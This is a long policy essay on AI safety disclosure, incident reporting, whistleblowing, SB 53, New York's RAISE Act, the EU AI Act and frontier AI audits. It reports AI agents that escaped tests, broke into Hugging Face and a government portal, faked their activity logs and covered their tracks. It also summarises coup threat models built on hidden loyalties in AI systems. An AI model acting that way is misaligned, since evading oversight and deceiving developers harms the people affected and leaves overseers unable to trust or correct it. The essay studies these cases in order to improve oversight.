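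Nobody noticed the incident for almost two months. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in in July had led the company to search its older records. Its security team had written up the case by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

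Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said he now thought it better to report early with partial information, and he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

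The extra month did not produce a reliable report. According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But IT-Online's list of what the model retrieved, taken from the company's public apology of 28 September, includes credentials. The two statements may refer to different kinds of credentials, but the minister's office depended on what OpenAI told it and could not have known that.

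The government was slow as well, which shows that a confidential report to a government does not guarantee that the public will hear about it soon. Services Australia's staff saw the email after almost 36 hours, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. By then a member of the minister's staff was worried that OpenAI might make the matter public, and the agency's head of information security had promised to ask the company to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches later in the month.

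The email came 83 days after the breach. A legal duty to report promptly, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome, could have removed the last 29 days, but the first 54 passed because OpenAI had not examined the records it held. It now uses about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Agents can make such cases harder to find. In a report on break-ins at government websites, the security firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

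### How secrecy could concentrate power

The Medicare case concerned an accident, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry more about what people might do deliberately. Their paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone who seizes a state needs many helpers, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep working. Any of them can refuse or warn others, which protects a democracy even when its formal institutions are weak. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group could seize a state without that help.

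Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems personally loyal to him. Someone inside a developer could train a model to have a secret loyalty. That loyalty might persist when an army or ministry adopted the model, or pass to later models it helped build. Finally, a handful of people could have sole access to a system far better than any other at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

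Secret loyalties in an AI system work only if they stay hidden, and sole access to a capability is much more dangerous when outsiders don't know the capability exists. A parliament cannot prepare for a system it has never heard of, and a rival company or public agency cannot ask for equal access to it. Stix and colleagues add that the gap between a company's internal models and its products could widen quickly if the company used those models to speed up its own research but sold much the same products as before. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share information about their models' capabilities, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the most powerful systems.

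This argument rests on plausible steps, and so far no actual case supports it. It also requires one group to be well ahead of everyone else, but American frontier developers are now seldom more than a few months apart. Heads of government could also abuse such a system, so telling only the government might make matters worse. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the most dangerous arrangement would give control over AI companies to those who already control the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

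### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, and a detailed account of a company's security would help a thief. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions one alleged case of spying, the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging confidential meetings at OpenAI. Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish. A full report on how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would show others how to do the same.

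Trade secrets give companies a reason to pay for research. If a company had to publish every new training method, competitors could use it without helping to pay for it, and the company would have less reason to develop another. Secrecy about methods can also serve safety. In September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". He also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. If he was right, the report could have encouraged that race by alerting competitors to a technique worth copying.

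Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, concluded in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the effects of openness depend on what a developer is open about. Sharing safety techniques helps everyone to be careful, and openness about goals lets others judge what a developer is trying to do. Sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities can do harm in the long run, because it helps followers catch up, and a closer race leaves the leader less room for caution. Bostrom thought that greater openness would bring mostly benefits in the short term. He also noted that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the technology, the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe.

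Most of these objections are to publication, and they have much less force against disclosure to a small body that can keep a secret. A regulator can read the results of a weapons test without publishing them, and can learn about a new training method without passing it to a competitor. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before they start using a model internally and give it to cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. The company would not have to share the model's weights, though each additional person who reads a document might leak or lose it.

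Limited disclosure weakens democratic oversight. Voters cannot judge an agency's response to a report they have never seen, and the agency may prefer to avoid that scrutiny. Publishing some facts from each confidential report would reduce this problem. The public could learn that an incident had happened, when the company found out and when it told the authorities, without learning how to repeat it.

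### Whistleblowers and the law

Employees know most of what outsiders cannot see, and companies have reason to fear their disapproval. Wiblin points out that a company will find it harder to keep and recruit talent if its staff conclude that they are "the bad guys". In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and never to mention the agreement itself, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted at the time. Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms within days of Piper's article and released former staff from them.

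A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them came from legal conduct. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, tolerate open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks if these channels failed.

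California enacted part of this in SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but it has not become law.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
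| For reporting what | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or a superior |
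| Remedies | A lawsuit, with legal fees if the employee wins | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages, through the Department of Labor and then the courts |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the employee who made a report. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects only a small group, so a salesperson or a contractor who came across the same evidence would have to rely on older laws, which mostly concern illegal conduct.

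If an OpenAI employee had wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare portal breach in August, they would have struggled to call it a catastrophic risk because it had hurt nobody. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists foreign governments, journalists or independent safety researchers among those to whom an employee may report. Journalists and independent researchers are often the people best able to understand a technical warning and explain it to others.

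Some employees resign and speak publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic with a public warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the investigation had shaken him. His warning carried weight because of where he had worked, and it spread widely. Other employees posted their own estimates of the danger, and Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace soon afterwards. The public can learn from a resignation that insiders are frightened, but it does not get the documents it would need to judge whether they are right.

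### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and its later investigation, carried by the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. All three had pressed the company to preserve its ability to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Staff had used these records to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Over the summer Balesni and others drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to adopt designs that would hide this reasoning. Wang had also signed an open letter by AI employees calling for an international slowdown. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

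After The Information's report on Astra, OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected the three employees of passing secrets about model design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR with the investigation. They asked the employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the employees had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

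OpenAI says the researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes the company's statement that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

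The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally why he was fired, that the reason concerned how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so its reason for dismissing Wang is unclear.

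Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without the evidence from the leak inquiry. A company that faces real espionage has to investigate leaks, and disappearing messages make that harder, although Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But a vague accusation deters more people from speaking than a precise one, because colleagues cannot tell which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. That fear could arise even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. The Free Press Journal recalls a similar dispute in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

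SB 53 would help the three only if they could show that they lost their jobs for a protected report. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, who may well count as the right recipients. He would also need reasonable cause to believe that the new designs posed a specific and catastrophic danger. Conversations with METR or Greenblatt fall outside the act because neither is a public authority. A rule that let safety staff speak to approved auditors, and set out what they may share, would protect both sides better. Korbak has asked companies for such rules.

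### Journalists, subpoenas and agency inquiries

Journalists can publish information that no statute allows employees to give them. They revealed the non-disparagement terms and the Astra technique. On 29 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, The New York Times also reported that OpenAI staff had warned executives about weak security and testing before some agents escaped. But journalists depend on people who may lose their jobs for talking, and they cannot force a company to answer their questions.

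A legislature can at least summon witnesses to testify in public. Altman declined to appear at the Australian inquiry, but Kwon flew to Sydney, apologised and answered questions. The emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman requested them, and they showed that both the government and the company had delayed. In Washington, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January, and Lau and colleagues report that the party plans to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A company could still resist a subpoena for months, because Congress usually has to go to court to enforce it or ask the Justice Department, which answers to the president, to prosecute.

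The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act without waiting for the new Congress. The Washington Post reported on 30 September that the commission had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, though The Standard noted that its scope was unclear. The commission can demand internal documents and sworn answers, including about unreleased models. It generally has to keep what it obtains confidential, so the public may learn little unless the commission brings a case or publishes its findings.

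## Laws that make companies publish safety information

Disclosure laws require companies to publish or report certain facts routinely, whereas subpoenas and agency inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong. The idea gained support in the autumn of 2024, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have needed a kill switch and a yearly outside audit, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

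Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball still disagreed about SB 1047 when they wrote their proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation, a few weeks after the bill was vetoed. They wanted each company to tell the public when it first saw a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, in one of its models. The company would not have to explain how it had achieved the capability, and a government body could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell a fault from intended behaviour. They would publish each "safety case" too, which is the company's argument that its model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact these documents, and scientists could criticise them, but no official would have to approve them. Finally, Kokotajlo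 and Ball wanted whistleblower protections, using SB 1047's text as a starting point.

They could agree on all this because none of it required them to settle how dangerous AI is. Both were deeply uncertain about the next ten years. They feared harmful laws, but also that an ill-informed public might fail to act when it needed to. Better information would reduce both risks, and they judged that disclosure could do less damage than other kinds of regulation if it turned out to be a mistake. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

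### California's SB 53

California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take almost four months to do that many. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds a set limit.

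A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about that risk. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The act does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are adequate. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

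The company publishes the short report described earlier with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers' risk summaries must include the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough. The duty starts only at release, so the public may learn of a dangerous capability months after the company does, which Kokotajlo and Ball's first measure was meant to prevent. The act also does not require companies to publish the goals they train for, and a summary of test results is much less than a safety case.

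For models in internal use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
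- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the clause on deception covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone or caused great damage. A developer does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone is physically harmed. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

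Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what sort of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. A large developer that fails to publish or report, makes false statements about risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller company that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would not risk this penalty.

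The public therefore sees the frameworks and the reports on released models. Only officials see incident reports and the summaries on internal use, both of which the act exempts from public records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, with the figures combined and the names removed.

### New York and the European Union

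New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same four kinds of incident as California's law, and most of the other wording matches too. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

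The differences mostly make New York stricter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe so. Its framework must explain "in detail" how it handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and must agree before a company can send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must also register, name their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The office publishes a list of registered developers. It can write rules, and may consider requiring further reports, without a new statute.

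The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, so the regulator learns about it before release. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

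Much of the detail of the EU's rules is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies and others. Signing it is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Code as published in July 2025, signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They only have to publish summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European regulator may therefore learn more than California's, while the European public learns less, except about training data, because developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on.

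| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same | 10^25 operations |
| Content | Public framework and model reports; confidential summaries on internal use | The same, with a more detailed framework and registration | Framework and model reports for the regulator; public summary of training content |
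| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

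For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million for each violation under California's law and $600 million under the European law. A company that does not comply with an information request or denies access for an evaluation can also face a separate European fine of up to 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

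### One intrusion under three laws

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model, partly in New York. On Monday 1 March 2027, the model escapes its test environment, breaks into a German manufacturer's server and copies customer records. Nobody gets hurt. The company discovers the intrusion at noon on 8 March and works out what happened within minutes.

In California the company probably has nothing to report, because a model's access to somebody else's system is not in itself a critical safety incident. If the model had also falsified its logs to deceive the company, and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have until 23 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services. New York uses the same definition, but the report would be due at the Department of Financial Services by noon on 11 March. In both states the 24-hour rule applies only to events that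 already count as critical safety incidents, so it would not require a report of the access alone, even if the victim were a hospital whose patients were in danger.

Under the European Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if it injures no one. The company would have to send the AI Office a first report within five days, by 13 March. It might reply that the AI Act does not apply to a model that was never on the market, a view some legal experts hold, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official quoted in the article said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official's argument would be much harder to make if the manufacturer were in Ohio.

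None of these reports would go to the public. Neither state's act requires the company to tell the manufacturer, though data protection law might. If the incident counted at all, it would appear in the states' annual reports from January 2028, without the company's name.

### The record so far

A similar case has already come up under California's law. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That is debatable, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of their developer. The attack happened during a test, but the act exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking skills. The state would still have had to find that the deception showed a materially increased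 catastrophic risk.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill but has now asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

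The first public allegation of a violation came in February 2026, a month after the act took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

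OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had not found that ability in this one. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already outscored all others on tests of autonomous work. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

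By early September 2026, neither the complaint nor the Hugging Face attack had led to a publicly known penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the attack, and *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), from the Iowa Attorney General, records a similar demand for answers by 15 states. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Outsiders can check whether a framework is on a company's website, but not whether the company has sent its summaries on internal use or whether the state has ever received an incident report. New York has had nothing to enforce yet.

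The European Commission gained its enforcement powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026, and in the last week of that month it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

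The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, starting in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that more questions followed on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports. But the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Even when the law requires reporting, companies cannot report information they do not have, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach also showed.

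Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Those requests have not led to a fine or formal finding against either company so far.

### Standards that companies write for themselves

Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, complained in 2025 that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", as Transformer reported. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety framework and punishes it for lying about it, but the company still decides what the framework promises. A company can only break promises it has made, so it has an incentive to write a vague framework, which is legally safer than a precise one. It can also weaken an inconvenient promise if it publishes the change and a justification in time.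 In the Midas dispute, OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests and then explained what the rule had meant.

One argument for letting companies design their own precautions is that nobody yet knows what the right standard is. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour for a legislature to adopt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which legislators based SB 53, called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that rules written too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could expose society to serious harm. The law leaves the precautions to the companies because they have much of the expertise, and it produces evidence for better rules later.

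This is a good reason to let companies write the first version, but not to leave their claims unchecked. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law, want California to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no express power to question a company or examine a model, so the office is barely a forum in Bovens's sense.

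The European Commission can demand documents from companies, evaluate a model itself if their answers are inadequate, and impose a fine. It also has a standard, the Code of Practice, which the companies helped to shape but did not write alone. They can decline to sign it.

### What a compute threshold misses

Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to improve a model after its main training, and critics of compute thresholds worry that these improvements escape the law. California and New York cover some of them by counting the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a model whose original training took 9 × 10^25 operations is below their threshold of 10^26. If the developer adds reinforcement learning that takes another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

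If the developer instead gives the original model better tools and lets it reason ten times as long before it answers, the count stays at 9 × 10^25 however capable the system becomes, because neither change is training. Distillation can also give a model many of a larger model's abilities with much less computation than it took to train the larger one. Europe's lower threshold would cover the original model from the start, but it also covers models that are well behind the frontier.

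A company must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model already above the threshold, but the company defines in its own framework how much modification counts as substantial. Several small improvements could together make a model far more capable without requiring a new report.

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a company can work out before training whether the law will apply, whereas it may not know what a model can do until it has built and tested it. California's legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. They wrote into SB 53 that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. Any change would still need a new law. The European Commission can act sooner because the AI Act lets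 it designate a model below the threshold, but it must first establish that the model's capabilities match those of models above the threshold.

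## Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

A better threshold would bring the right companies under a disclosure law, but it would not make their reports easier to check. Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model gave novices no useful help with a biological weapon. Readers cannot tell how hard the testers tried, whether they tested the version now on sale, or whether the company left out a worse result. Publishing everything would expose dangerous details and trade secrets, and few readers could interpret it. In other industries, an independent auditor sees the confidential records and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can use.

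Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* how audits of frontier AI could work. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from demand for audits, but they openly acknowledge that an audit can establish little at present.

### What an audit would examine

In their plan, auditors verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. They also judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of weights or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

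Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a true finding about one product can mislead. A company runs many models at once, and an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the experimental internal model that entered the Australian Medicare portal. Findings also go out of date if a company loosens a filter or gives a model a new tool a week after the auditors leave, since their conclusion may no longer hold even though the model is the same. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm as an agent taking many small steps. And a company can guard its public service well but leave its models' weights exposed to theft.

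Auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how the company makes safety decisions. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company has not announced. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read documents on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

### Levels of assurance

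What outsiders can conclude from an audit depends on what the auditors saw and what they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | Time | What the auditors can see and do | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of one system; read some internal documents; rely on the company's written statements | The system did well or badly in these tests, if the company's statements are true |
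| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | See some of the internal workings of key systems, samples of logs and records of computing use; interview staff; repeat some of the company's tests | The main safeguards exist, and the auditors would probably have noticed serious mistakes |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; examine anything that causes concern | Subtle errors are unlikely, and deliberate deception would be difficult |
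| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Understand all the company's systems, hardware and decisions | The company is not deceiving the auditors about anything important |

If a company says that it tests every internal model for hacking skills, auditors at AAL-1 might have only its signed statement. At AAL-2 they could repeat some of the tests and compare the list of models with the records of computing use, so they would question a large unexplained training run. But the company supplies those records and could falsify them. At AAL-4 the auditors would account for the hardware themselves, which would make a model very hard to hide.

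The assurance level describes how sure the auditors are, not how well the company did. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they regarded AAL-1 as the best existing practice and expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need research, so audits that can reliably detect fraud, which an international agreement would probably need, are not yet available.

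### Four ways to examine a company

*Internal audit* is the oldest arrangement and the least visible to the public. Internal auditors, who may be employees or contractors, examine a company's controls and report directly to its board, so that the managers they examine cannot suppress the findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three things that internal auditors could check. Findings about a model's behaviour are the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round safeguards. Findings about security and monitoring systems stay valid longer. Checks on who can approve or stop a release are cheap and stay valid longest, but they reveal little about the model. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks covered company-wide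 controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Internal auditors could fill that gap for the board, but outsiders would still have to trust the board to act.

*Periodic third-party audits* bring in outsiders for a limited task. METR has come closest to this so far. It had said earlier, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments with AI companies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report, then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Such reviews test the company's own argument, and the company decides whether to invite one.

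In *government testing*, a public body acts as the auditor. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they found that users could get answers the safeguards should have blocked. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which developers fixed problems that the two governments' testers had found. Much of this work has since become less open. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the American government keeps its review rules private.

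*Embedded evaluators* stay inside the company and can follow its work from week to week. The table compares all four as they operate now.

| | Who appoints them | Who pays | What they see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, with the board's approval | The company | In principle, everything | The board |
| Periodic third-party audit | Usually the company | Usually the company, though METR takes no fee | What the contract or the law allows | The company, and the public in edited form |
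| Embedded evaluators | The company | METR's donors, in Anthropic's case | Almost what the company's own risk staff see | The company, and the public with redactions |
| Government testing | The government, with the company's agreement | Taxpayers | Mainly models before release | The government and the company; sometimes the public |

In three of the four cases, the company chooses who examines it. In the fourth, a government chooses its own testers, but under a voluntary agreement the company still decides whether to admit them.

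### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

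These terms followed a dispute. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to one of Reuters' sources. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

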